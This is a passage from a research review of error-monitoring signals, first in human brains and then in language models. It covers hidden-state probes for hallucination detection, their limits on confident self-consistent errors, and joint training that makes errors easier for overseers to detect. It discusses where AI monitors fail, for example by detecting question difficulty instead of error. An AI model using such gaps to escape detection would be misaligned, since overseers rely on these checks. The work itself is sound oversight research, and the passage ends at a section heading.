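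Another explanation is that the stimuli were hard to perceive. Maier and colleagues point out that studies finding a larger ERN for noticed errors have often used blurred, masked or very similar stimuli. If someone never saw the stimulus properly, the brain has no correct answer to compare with the response, so the ERN is smaller and the person is less likely to report the error. The two would then vary together without either causing the other. But Wessel, cited by Shalgi and Deouell, reviewed thirteen studies and concluded that degraded stimuli do not account for the pattern.

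*Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* calls the association between the ERN and awareness "not unequivocal" and lists further studies that found none. The betting experiment measured awareness more strictly than the eye-movement study did, and it casts real doubt on the claim that the ERN is the same with and without awareness. But it does not affect the finding that people correct errors they do not report. Some part of the brain must have registered those errors, regardless of what scalp recordings show.

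### Errors that people report without the early signal

Studies of people with brain damage can show whether people need the early signal to report an error. Maier and colleagues tested seven men with damage to the front part of the ACC and the neighbouring prefrontal cortex, caused in every case by a burst aneurysm in the same artery. They compared them with seven healthy men and seven men who had damage outside the frontal lobes. Everyone did 512 trials of a flanker task with arrowheads, and after each response said "giusto" (correct) or "sbagliato" (wrong).

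In the patients with ACC damage, the voltage after errors was only 1.79 microvolts more negative than after correct responses, compared with 9.62 in the healthy group and 10.6 in the patients with damage elsewhere. Yet the patients with ACC damage reported their errors about as well as the others did. They scored 97.7 on a measure of how well people tell errors from correct responses, where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. The healthy group scored 99.0 and the other patients 97.7. The Pe did not differ reliably between the groups either.

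The difference shrank because the patients' voltage was negative after correct responses as well as after errors. Their voltage after errors was not reliably different from that of the other groups.

| Group | After errors (µV) | After correct responses (µV) | Difference (µV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the front of the ACC | −3.67 | −1.89 | −1.79 |
| Healthy | −4.39 | +5.23 | −9.62 |
| Damage outside the frontal lobes | −6.14 | +4.43 | −10.6 |

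The patients therefore still produced the negative voltage, but it had lost most of the contrast between errors and correct responses that made it informative. If the voltage alone made people believe they had made an error, the patients should have called many correct responses wrong, but they did not. Maier and colleagues suggest that the damaged area normally supplies information about how much an error matters, and that the part of the ACC behind it produces a negative voltage by default when this information is missing.

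The damage did affect the patients' accuracy after an error. Healthy people's error rate was 3.7 percentage points lower on the trial after a mistake than on the trial after a correct response. The patients' rate was 1.8 points higher, although this figure is too uncertain to show that they got worse. Slowing after errors did not differ reliably between the groups. In both this study and the eye-movement study, slowing went with awareness of the error. The patients lost the gain in accuracy along with the early signal, but not the slowing.

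Seven patients are a small sample, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge. The task could also have hidden a moderate impairment, because it was an easy test of awareness. People could see the arrowheads clearly, and all three groups scored close to perfect on reporting errors.

A more recent experiment with healthy people removed the early signal in another way. In Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025), *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error-Related Negativity*, participants had to press whichever of three buttons was assigned to the middle letter in a row. The letters on either side always belonged to a different button, and the researchers told participants that pressing the outer letters' button was always an error. On a third of the trials, a meaningless pattern replaced the middle letter. Participants then couldn't know the right answer, but they could still know they were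 wrong if they pressed the outer letters' button.

Of the 33 participants, 21 regularly recognised these errors. Dumsky and colleagues analysed only this group, which reported 81.6% of the errors, close to the 84.0% reported when the middle letter was visible. When these participants pressed one of the other two buttons, they gave the right answer, that they were unsure, on 93% of trials. The same kind of error produced an ERN of 1.25 microvolts when the middle letter was visible. Without a visible middle letter, the difference from correct responses was 0.08 microvolts, which is indistinguishable from zero, but a Pe still appeared.

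The comparison is the weak point of this result. Nobody could respond correctly on purpose when the middle letter was missing, so the researchers had to use correct responses from trials on which it was visible, and they chose those that showed it for 133 milliseconds. When they used correct responses from the 250-millisecond trials instead, they found a difference of 0.55 microvolts (p = 0.011). Dumsky and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the two sets of correct responses. That explanation is plausible, but the second result makes the absence of an ERN less certain than the first comparison suggests.

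If the result holds, people have at least two ways of knowing that they were wrong. They can compare their response with the correct answer, or they can recognise that it breaks a rule. The ERN seems to require the correct answer, whereas the Pe and people's reports of their errors do not. An earlier experiment by Charles and colleagues, which Shalgi and Deouell describe, gave similar evidence. People who could not consciously see a stimulus guessed better than chance whether their response to it had been wrong, and these errors produced no ERN.

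### Reports based on the wrong evidence

Typing is a clear case where a person's behaviour reflects their errors accurately but their report does not. In *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists* (Logan and Crump, 2010), skilled typists typed words while a computer secretly corrected some of their errors on the screen and inserted errors into some words they had typed correctly.

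When the researchers asked about errors, the typists tended to go by the screen. They took credit for words that the computer had corrected and accepted blame for errors that it had inserted. But their typing slowed after a real error, even when the screen showed the right word, and did not slow after an inserted one. Logan and Crump infer that typists have two processes for detecting errors, one that monitors keystrokes and another that monitors the text on the screen. They measured typing speed and reports, not brain activity, so the study doesn't show whether an ERN accompanied the slowing.

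The typists' explicit reports were reasonable given what they could see, and would have been accurate if the screen had shown what they actually typed. Ordinary typing would therefore not have revealed that the reports and the finger movements depended on different evidence. The researchers found this only by making the two sources disagree.

### Confabulation in patients

In medicine, a confabulation is a false memory that someone produces without meaning to deceive. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* describes patients who feel strongly that they are right and resist correction. The mildest confabulations are wrong items in a memory test or passing false statements in conversation. Others are fantastic stories with no basis in reality, and some are beliefs that patients act on. *Get real* describes a retired psychiatrist, hospitalized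 after a burst aneurysm, who repeatedly tried to leave because she was convinced she had to meet her patients.

The neurologist Armin Schnider attributes such cases to a failure of reality filtering. On his theory, the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes, normally checks whether a memory or thought relates to the present. The psychiatrist's memory of seeing patients may have been real, but nothing marked it as belonging to the past. In his account, patients sincerely say false things because the filter doesn't produce this signal.

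Schnider and colleagues test the filter by showing people the same pictures in two runs and asking which ones have already appeared in the current run. In the first run people can rely on familiarity, because a familiar picture must be a repeat. In the second run every picture is familiar, so they have to judge whether they have already seen it in this run or only in the first. According to *Get real*, the test reliably separates patients who confuse reality from healthy people. Schnider's review *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* adds that the severity of patients' memory loss is only weakly related to how disoriented they are, so poor memory alone is unlikely to explain the confusion.

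*No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* lists several competing theories of confabulation: memory loss combined with poor planning and control, a failure to monitor what memory retrieves, a disturbed sense of time, a wish to fill embarrassing gaps in memory, and a bias towards pleasant memories. The gap-filling theory has the clearest evidence against it. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* cites studies that asked confabulating patients questions such as what they did on 13 March 1985. Like healthy people, they said they didn't know. The same paper notes that some confabulations are unpleasant, which limits how much wishful thinking can explain.

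The evidence for a failed monitoring signal is suggestive at best. Schnider writes in his own review that reality filtering is not yet acknowledged as a distinct brain function. A test that separates patients from healthy people shows that the patients have lost some ability, but several of the competing theories would also predict a loss. Researchers could distinguish the theories better by recording brain activity while a patient retrieves true and false memories, and checking whether a particular signal is missing for the false ones.

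Confabulation also seems to be a different failure from the loss of the ERN. The psychiatrist's aneurysm was in the anterior communicating artery, the same artery affected in Maier and colleagues' patients, who recognised their wrong button presses almost perfectly. This compares different people with different injuries, but it is a reason not to assume that one general error monitor checks both actions and memories. The analogy with confabulation in language models is also limited, because the confabulating patients could say "I don't know" when a question called for it, and their false memories were often real ones out of place.

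### How well a single error can be detected

Most of the results so far are averages over many trials, but an overseer has to judge one response at a time. Plewan, Wascher and colleagues (2016), in *Classifying Response Correctness across Different Task Sets*, measured how well a classifier can judge single responses using EEG recordings from 20 people. Each person did a flanker task and a harder task, deciding whether a rotated letter was also mirrored. For each response, the researchers took the average voltage at five electrodes during the ERN and at five during the Pe. They trained a separate classifier for each person on equal numbers of errors and correct responses, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

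| Trained on | Tested on | ERN only | Pe only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flanker | Flanker | 79% | 79% | 86% |
| Rotation | Rotation | 69% | 71% | 75% |
| Flanker | Rotation | 61% | 64% | 67% |
| Rotation | Flanker | 68% | 68% | 75% |

Classifiers trained on one task also worked on the other, but less accurately. A classifier trained on the flanker task was 8 points less accurate on the rotation task than one trained on rotation, and the loss in the other direction was 11 points. These are averages, and results varied widely between people. Accuracy within the flanker task ranged from 73% to 96%. When the classifier was trained on one task and tested on the other, the result was statistically significant for only 10 of the 20 people in one direction and 13 in the other.

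These figures come from equal numbers of errors and correct responses, so they overstate how useful the classifier would be in practice. People made errors on only about 14% of flanker trials. If the classifier correctly identifies 86% of errors and 86% of correct responses, only half of its alarms would be real errors. People made errors on about 18% of rotation trials, and the same calculation for the classifier trained on the flanker task and applied to rotation shows that 30% of its alarms would be real errors.

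Engineers have tried to use these signals in brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands for a device. When the device misreads the user, the brain produces a similar pattern about a quarter of a second after the user sees the mistake. Engineers group these responses with the ERN and Pe as error-related potentials. In *Errare machinale est* (2014), Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán reviewed more than a decade of this work and found that studies often reported accuracies between 70% and 80%. In one flanker study with seven people, accuracy reached 91%.

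Even an imperfect error signal can help when commands are unreliable. In one experiment, two people moved a cursor by imagining movements, and the system undid a step whenever it detected an error-related potential. Detection was 80% accurate, and the share of wrong commands fell from about 30% to below 9%. As a rough calculation, if 30 of 100 commands are wrong and the detector correctly classifies 80% of both right and wrong commands, it cancels 24 wrong commands and 14 right ones. Of the 62 that remain, 6 are wrong, or about 10%. The user has to repeat the 38 cancelled commands. Even with these repeats, the system conveyed three times as much information in the same time. In a test with 13 people, a similar method raised accuracy from about 70% to 80%.

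The same approach does much worse when errors are rare. In another study that Chavarriaga and colleagues describe, nine people typed numbers that a computer dictated. The classifier caught 69% of wrong keystrokes but also flagged 48% of correct ones. Participants mistyped between 0.4% and 3.6% of keystrokes. Even for the person who made the most errors, only about 5% of such a classifier's alarms would be correct. Having few errors to train on probably also made the classifier less accurate.

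Error-related potentials have some properties that a monitor needs. Classifiers kept their accuracy when researchers tested them several months later. Across three tasks, in which people watched a cursor, a simulated robot arm and a real one, the signals were similar in shape and size but arrived at different times. Engineers may therefore be able to adapt a classifier to a new task instead of training one from scratch. But the signals tend to be smaller when people only watch a device than when they control it, and accuracy tends to fall in realistic settings. *Error-related potentials*, a 2022 editorial by Pires, Castelo-Branco and colleagues, still listed low accuracy on single trials, the need for calibration, and poor generalisation across tasks and people among the unsolved problems.

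### Questions for an engineered signal

These findings suggest that a system may have more than one error signal. The brain has at least an early response (the ERN) that seems to depend on knowing the correct answer and a later one (the Pe) that tracks awareness of the error. People may also correct an error that they never report. Plewan and colleagues got better results from the ERN and Pe together than from either alone, and which one was more useful varied from person to person. A probe that separates a language model's right answers from its wrong ones could similarly be using a mixture of signals. Its overall score would not show which signals it relied on or which would still work on a different task.

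A signal may also mark something that usually accompanies error rather than error itself. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues describe an experiment by Scheffers and Coles in which people responded to letters that were hard to see and rated how sure they were that each response was right or wrong. Correct responses that people were sure were wrong produced a large ERN, and errors that they were sure were right produced a small one. The ERN followed the mismatch between the response and what the person believed the answer to be. Scheffers and Coles took this as evidence against the conflict account, because conflict should be greatest when people are unsure, and unsure responses had a smaller ERN. Shalgi and Deouell disagree, arguing that a conflict present at the moment of the response may be over by the time someone rates their confidence.

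On either reading, a confident false belief produces little or no signal. If an engineered signal works the same way, it will miss the errors an overseer most needs to find, which are those a model states confidently because its stored information is wrong. A test set should therefore include confident errors and hesitant correct answers, to distinguish a signal for error from a signal for doubt. A signal could also be responding to rare events rather than errors. When researchers studying error-related potentials raised the share of machine errors to 40% and 50%, the signals became smaller but did not disappear.

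A report and an internal signal can each fail while the other works, as the typists and the patients with ACC damage show. A language model asked whether its answer was wrong can reread that answer, so an accurate report doesn't show that it used any internal trace of the error. Developers would have to score the report and the signal separately, against independently identified errors. They could also alter the visible answer, as the typing experiment did, to see whether the report follows the altered text or the model's own computation.

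## What error signals language models carry before any special training

Training a model to produce an error signal is worthwhile only if it lets an overseer catch errors they could not have detected in the original model. Probes can already predict many of a model's mistakes without any change to its weights. Researchers disagree about how much these predictions depend on the hidden states, since a detector can often do nearly as well with the question, the answer and the model's output probabilities alone.

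### Predicting an error before the answer

Some errors are predictable before the model has written anything. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave a model with 4 billion parameters 444 programming problems and ran its programs against each problem's tests. The model's first attempt passed on 178 of them. A linear probe, given only the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, predicted whether the first attempt would pass with an average AUROC of 0.881 over 50 random splits into training and test problems.

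The length of the prompt also helps to predict failure, and a classifier that used length alone reached 0.657. Di Cicco therefore removed the linear effect of length from each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state:

adjusted hⱼ = hⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼ·L)

Here hⱼ is one entry of the hidden state and L is the number of tokens in the prompt. A regression on the training problems gives aⱼ and bⱼ. A probe fitted to the adjusted numbers still had an AUROC of 0.842.

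The hidden state clearly held more information about the outcome than prompt length did. But the set mixed easy, medium and hard problems, and Di Cicco did not compare the probe with a classifier given the difficulty labels or the problem text. The probe may therefore have mainly detected which problems were hard. The study also covers only one small model.

Orgad and colleagues found an early signal on trivia questions too. On Mistral-7b-instruct, a probe at the end of the question had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.85 at the token containing the answer. Across most of their models and datasets, the signal was strong just after the prompt, weakened as the model wrote, and peaked at the answer. A reading taken before the answer can reflect only the question and how well the model generally handles it, so it can't distinguish a correct attempt from a wrong attempt at the same question.

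### The gap between what probes detect and what models say

A model's hidden states can contain a clear trace of an error that its stated confidence does not reflect. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave small models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and secretly replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, such as a result ten times too large. In all five setups they tested, a probe separated the altered problems from the unaltered ones with an AUROC above 0.98. It also detected kinds of error absent from its training data. No signal they report from the output probabilities had an AUROC above 0.70. When the researchers asked the models for a confidence score, the scores collapsed to two values, and answers with the high value were wrong about as often as answers with the low one.

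However, the same probe was close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. A model sometimes recovers from a wrong intermediate result and sometimes carries it forward, and the probe's score did not distinguish the two cases. A high AUROC for detecting errors in the text therefore does not show that a probe can predict a wrong final answer.

The researchers also wrote the errors themselves. A model can probably detect an inserted error such as 12 × 3 = 360 more easily than its own mistake, because whatever caused the mistake may also affect its check.

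### How question difficulty can pass for self-knowledge

A detector that recognises hard questions but has no information about any particular answer can have an AUROC as high as that of many published probes. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. A random wrong answer then comes from a hard question with probability 70/80, and a random right answer comes from an easy one with probability 90/120. If we pair a random wrong answer with a random right one, both are true in 66% of pairs, and the detector ranks these correctly. In another 31%, the two questions are equally hard, and the detector ranks the pair correctly half the time. Its AUROC is therefore about 0.66 + 0.31/2 = 0.81.

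*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tests for this by comparing a probe with classifiers that use only features of the prompt, including which of three categories the question belongs to. The shares of correct answers in these categories were 62.2%, 33.3% and 19.5%. The probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers across all questions, but 2.5 points less accurate on obscure questions alone. Both differences are smaller than the variation between test runs. The paper also explains that correctness may be harder to read than some other properties because hidden states must encode the model's own decision to answer or refuse, but need not represent whether an answer is true, which depends on the world.

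Another way to look for self-knowledge is to compare how well a model's errors can be predicted from its own hidden states and from another model's. If the error signal is private to the model, its own hidden states should work better. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems, using probes that read the hidden state at the end of the question. On the full test sets, another model's hidden states predicted errors as well as the model's own did for all three models on maths, and for two of the three on factual questions.

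Models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, which could hide a private signal. Pairs of models agreed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems, so the researchers also tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own hidden states now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, which was statistically significant in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but no advantage in maths. This suggests that models carry some private information about which facts they can recall. But the private signal was small, and all the probes detected errors only weakly on these questions, scoring much lower than on the full sets.

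An overseer may be able to detect hallucinations in finished text without the hidden states of the model that wrote it. *Grounding Probes* feeds the text to a separate observer model and fits a probe to the observer's hidden states, which gives an AUROC of 0.894 when all tasks are pooled. The average AUROC within each task is lower, at 0.859, because differences in hallucination rates between tasks raise the pooled score.

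The cleanest way to control for difficulty is to compare several answers to the same question. A detector that recognises only hard questions would give a right answer and a wrong answer the same score, so it could rank such pairs no better than chance, or 50%. Kirin's probe ranked 74% of these pairs correctly on logic puzzles, so it must have detected something besides difficulty. A later check of 237 pairs found that the model committed to the wrong answer sooner than to the right one in 78% of them. The probe ranked 76% of the pairs where this happened correctly, but only 52% of the rest. It may have been detecting that the model was about to answer too soon.

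Premature answering is useful to detect, but a simple classifier based on word frequencies in the text did as well as the probe on the same 48 tokens. The probe's result also did not clearly carry over to other settings. It ranked 53% of pairs correctly on school maths problems and 57% on another version of the model, and neither figure is distinguishable from chance. Comparisons within a question therefore provide only limited evidence that hidden states reveal errors an overseer couldn't find by reading the text.

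### What hidden states add to the output

Output confidence can mislead researchers in a similar way. Models are often less confident when they are wrong, and they compute their output probabilities from their hidden states. A probe on those states can therefore predict errors well by recovering a confidence level that the overseer could have read directly from the output.

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much of a probe's signal remains after controlling for the model's confidence. The probes predicted how badly a model would guess each next token of ordinary text (its loss), which is a narrower target than factual error. Carmichael ranked the probe's scores and the model's losses, removed the part of each that confidence and the magnitude of the hidden state could explain, and correlated what was left. For the small model GPT-2,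 this lowered the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289. Also controlling for how widely the model spread its probabilities over possible tokens lowered it to 0.211. Across 14 models, controlling for only confidence and hidden-state magnitude removed an average of 60.3% of the signal.

Much of a probe's apparent lead can come from the choice of baseline. In the trivia experiment by Orgad and colleagues, the probe had an AUROC of 0.85. Averaging the model's raw token scores over the whole response gave 0.60, but using only the lowest score among the answer's tokens gave 0.75.

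Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a much stronger baseline. It combined the answer, its format, its full text, the prompt, and a set of confidence measures that included token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. They then measured the gain from adding hidden states:

gain = AUROC(baseline + hidden states) − AUROC(baseline)

They tested two models on two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model was given a description of a weakness or attack technique and had to name its catalogue identifier. An answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that does not exist. The other was multiple choice.

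| Task | Model | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Identifiers | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

The tiny gains on identifiers are weak evidence about open-ended writing in general. The same identifier could appear in both the training and test data, so a classifier could learn which ones were fake. On Qwen's answers, a classifier given only the identifiers scored 0.9826, which left almost no room for improvement.

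On multiple choice, the fairer test, the hidden states alone scored higher than everything in the baseline combined, though much of their information overlapped with it. When the researchers added Llama's full explanation to the baseline, the gain from adding the hidden states fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387. The gain also depended on the type of probe. With a small neural network instead of a linear probe, Qwen's gain on multiple choice fell from 0.0289 to 0.0045.

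For long reasoning, a classifier that uses only the text can predict whether the final answer is correct almost as well as a probe of the model's hidden states. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard maths problems. Their probe achieved an AUROC of 0.81 at both sizes. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 on the smaller model and 0.77 on the larger. The probe's leads were reliably above zero, but smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had decided in advance to require as evidence that it was using information from the hidden states.

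A detector may also beat output confidence on ready-made answers but fail on answers that a model writes itself. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) derived a scoring direction by averaging the difference between the hidden states of correct and incorrect answers over 50 science questions. Scoring individual answers with this direction gave an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability the model gave to the answer. But using it to choose among five answers that a model had written to each trivia question lowered accuracy from 36.0% to 35.3%, although perfect choices would have raised it to 46.7%. The researchers attribute this failure to a mismatch in format, since the direction came from short answers and the model wrote its trivia answers as sentences of varying length.

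These studies suggest that hidden states usually add some information, but much less than one would expect from a probe's AUROC alone. Using a probe can still take less compute, because it needs only one pass through the model, whereas measuring agreement requires the model to answer the same question several times.

### Errors that a model repeats

Many detectors rely on a model's wrong answers being unstable. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked at errors for which this is not true. For each wrong answer, they had the model answer the question 15 more times with some randomness. If all 16 answers had the same meaning, they counted the error as self-consistent. They then tested detectors on sets with equal numbers of self-consistent and inconsistent errors. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions:

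| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Spread of meanings across repeated answers | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe plus a second model's hidden states | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The method based on repeated answers fails almost by definition on self-consistent errors, because the answers all mean the same thing. The probe did best of the methods that used only one model, but it also lost much of its accuracy. This resembles the small ERN that Scheffers and Coles found when people were sure their wrong responses were right.

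The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly as models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters in one family and from 1 to 70 billion in another. Inconsistent errors became much rarer, so self-consistent errors made up a growing share of the total. The models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer. But much of the improvement can come from the second model's knowledge. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B's own hidden states scored 0.825 on that model's self-consistent errors, a probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama's hidden states scored 0.874, and the two together scored 0.879.

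Two models can also share an error. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. This rate depends on how often each model accepts false claims (p₁ and p₂) and on the correlation ρ between their errors:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.28, both will accept about 8.5%. The researchers measured this correlation between probes on different models, and it is no lower than the 0.25 between the models' written verdicts. Using probes instead of written verdicts reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. The models in this study judged fixed claims,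 so the correlation may differ when one model checks another's answers.

### Failures from missing ability

A model may get an answer wrong because of a slip that another attempt would avoid, or because it can't solve the problem. Subhnil and colleagues separated these cases by restarting the model's reasoning from many points along each failed attempt and counting how often it reached the right answer. They called a failure a capability gap if the success rate never exceeded 10% at any point, and a near miss if success was still possible at the last point. In a third group, the success rate started above 10% and then fell below it permanently, for example after a sign error that the model never corrected.

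The probe detected near misses most easily. On the larger model, it rated 47% of near misses as more likely right than wrong, compared with 81% of attempts that became hopeless partway and a share within two percentage points of that for capability gaps. An overseer who relied on this probe would mostly catch failures that a retry could fix and miss most of those that need a better model or a human.

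However, the hidden states may hold more information than this probe extracted. The researchers trained another probe on the same hidden states, with labels based partly on how often continuations succeeded rather than only on the final result. The original probe gave a hopeless attempt a higher chance of being correct than a near miss in 76% of pairs, while the new probe did so in only 40%. The probes also differed in other design choices, so the labels may not fully explain the improvement.

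Finding the step where an attempt went wrong was harder. No single probe did better than a rule that guessed a late step from the length of the reasoning alone. On the smaller model, a probe trained specifically to find that step failed to beat the rule in all ten runs.

### Transfer between skills

In 2024, Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several separate representations of truthfulness, because their probes transferred only between tasks that require similar skills. Later evidence is more mixed. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports that hallucination detectors trained on one domain do not generalise to others. Armstrong and colleagues also fitted a direction to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In most of their models, it was almost perpendicular to the direction for science questions. In three small models, the science direction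 raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 5 to 13 percentage points compared with choosing the most probable answer, while a direction fitted to TruthfulQA raised it by 38 to 45. On a sentence-completion test, the science direction lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points.

Other studies found more transfer when the task was to recognise whether a statement is true. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on one set of arithmetic statements had an average AUROC of 0.96 on factual statements. A probe trained on another arithmetic set transferred poorly, but it also reached 0.96 when the prompt told the model to assess whether the statement was true. So how well a probe transfers can depend on the prompt as well as its training data. On harder tasks, transfer failed whatever the prompt, because the hidden states for true and false statements overlapped too much.

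*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four. Probes trained on sycophancy, meaning answers that tell users what they want to hear, did not transfer to those five types. A probe trained on one unusual form of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on them, so it mostly ranked true and false statements the wrong way round. But a single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. Failed transfer is therefore weak evidence against a general direction, because a probe trained on narrow data may miss it. Probes also transferred better between sycophancy and the other types in models that had not received chat training, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning can make these representations less similar.

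### What training would have to add

An overseer can use a probe on an unmodified model to decide which outputs to check first, if the probe's training data covered similar tasks. The probe will often miss errors that the model makes consistently, and it may add little for an overseer who already has the text and the output probabilities. Fine-tuning therefore has to improve a detector that combines the probe with the text and output probabilities, as measured by Li and colleagues. If training only makes difficulty or confidence easier to read from the hidden states, the probe's AUROC will rise but the overseer will gain no new information.

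Self-consistent errors are the hardest to detect, because a model that has learned a false fact may have nothing in its hidden states to mark it as false. Labelled examples could teach the model that it is often wrong about, say, obscure dates, but a separate classifier could learn this from the same examples. Training can help more when the model has the right information but doesn't use it. Orgad and colleagues found such cases, where the model usually gave a wrong answer but a probe could identify the correct one among several the model had written.

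Some evidence suggests that training affects how readable a model's errors are. Carmichael compared models from the Pythia family, which share a training procedure but differ in size and shape. Three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads had almost no signal beyond output confidence, with correlations of about 0.10, while six models with other shapes had correlations of 0.21 to 0.38. Carmichael also followed two models with hidden states of the same length through training. Both had the signal at the earliest point measured. One still had it at the end, but the other lost it even as its next-token predictions kept improving. Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for keeping its errors readable, so better predictions don't guarantee a better signal. Carmichael proposes making the signal an explicit goal of training but did not test this.

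## Experiments that train a model to make its errors easier to detect

A few research groups have fine-tuned a model together with an error detector to make the model's errors easier to detect. In the two main experiments, detection AUROC rose by about 0.04 and 0.11. These gains are hard to interpret because joint training can also change what the model writes, and it lets the model's own layers perform part of the detection.

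### The joint objective

Joint detection training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

total loss = next-token loss + λ · detection loss

The next-token loss adds up −log P over the tokens of a training response, where P is the probability the model gave to each token. The detection loss compares the detector's estimate p for each token with a label y, which is 1 for a hallucinated token and 0 for any other:

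detection loss per token = −y·log p − (1 − y)·log(1 − p)

If a token is hallucinated, the detection loss is 0.11 for an estimate of 0.9 and 2.30 for an estimate of 0.1. The weight λ sets how much this loss counts.

To lower the total, training moves against its gradient. For a linear detector, p = σ(w·h + b), the gradient of the detection loss with respect to the hidden state h is

(p − y)·w

Suppose the detector gives a score of 0.3 to each of two tokens, one hallucinated and one correct. The gradient is −0.7w for the hallucinated token and 0.3w for the correct one. Training therefore pushes the hallucinated token's hidden state along w and the correct token's the opposite way, which makes the two easier to separate in the direction the detector uses. Training also updates w to fit the new hidden states.

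However, training can't move each hidden state independently. The model computes hidden states from the text, and the detection loss changes them by updating the adapter weights in the layers below the detector, which affect every token. An adapter can separate hallucinated tokens from correct ones only by using some pattern in the text so far. The pattern might be a conflict between the sentence and a fact the model has stored, or just a topic on which the model often makes mistakes. Using either would lower the detection loss. The layers above the detector receive no gradient from that loss, but the next-token loss can train them to work with the altered hidden states.

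### RAGognizer

*RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) applied this objective to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. The paper counted content as hallucinated if the documents did not support it.

The researchers collected statements from Wikipedia with references dated after 23 May 2024, so that the models could not have learned them in training. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote questions about these statements. In 2,315 prompts, the documents included the passage with the answer. In another 2,308, they included only similar passages without the answer, so the right response was to decline. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters responded to every prompt, giving 18,492 responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each response with the documents and marked the hallucinated tokens. These labels had an F1 of 95.4% against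 one person's judgements of 100 responses. The researchers used 40% of the data for training and 60% for testing.

The detector was a three-layer neural network that read the hidden state at the model's middle layer. The LoRA adapters had rank 32, meaning their thin matrices were 32 numbers wide, and λ was 1. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned other copies of the models on reference answers, without a detector.

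On Llama-2-7B, joint training raised the AUROC for separating hallucinated tokens from the rest, using middle-layer hidden states, from 78.9% to 89.6%. Fine-tuning on reference answers did not improve separability, and on Llama-3.1-8B it lowered it to 73.7%. Joint training also changed Llama-2-7B's behaviour:

| Llama-2-7B | Original | Reference answers only | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, all prompts | 56.98% | 43.83% | 13.29% |
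| Hallucination rate, answer in the documents | 43.02% | 60.89% | 15.53% |
| Hallucination rate, answer missing | 70.94% | 26.78% | 11.06% |
| Prompts declined (ideally 50%) | 23.04% | 66.63% | 45.21% |
| Well-formed responses | 99.93% | 99.86% | 98.41% |

The model trained on reference answers declined too often. The jointly trained model declined about as often as it should, and it hallucinated much less even when the documents contained the answer, so a general tendency to refuse can't explain the improvement.

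Ridder and colleagues attribute the fall in hallucinations entirely to the better separation at the middle layer, but their comparison doesn't isolate this cause because the two models differed in their training text as well as their losses. The detection loss needs responses with labelled hallucinations, so the jointly trained model learned from responses that language models had written, while the other model learned from reference answers. Llama-2-7B could have learned when to decline from the newer models' responses, if its training data included them. Training on the same responses with λ set to 0 would show how much the detection loss contributed.

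The size of the effect also depends on the model. Joint training cut the hallucination rate of Qwen3-4B, a newer model, by about a third, from an already low 5.57% of prompts to 3.59%, compared with a cut of three quarters for Llama-2-7B.

### A clearer signal or different answers

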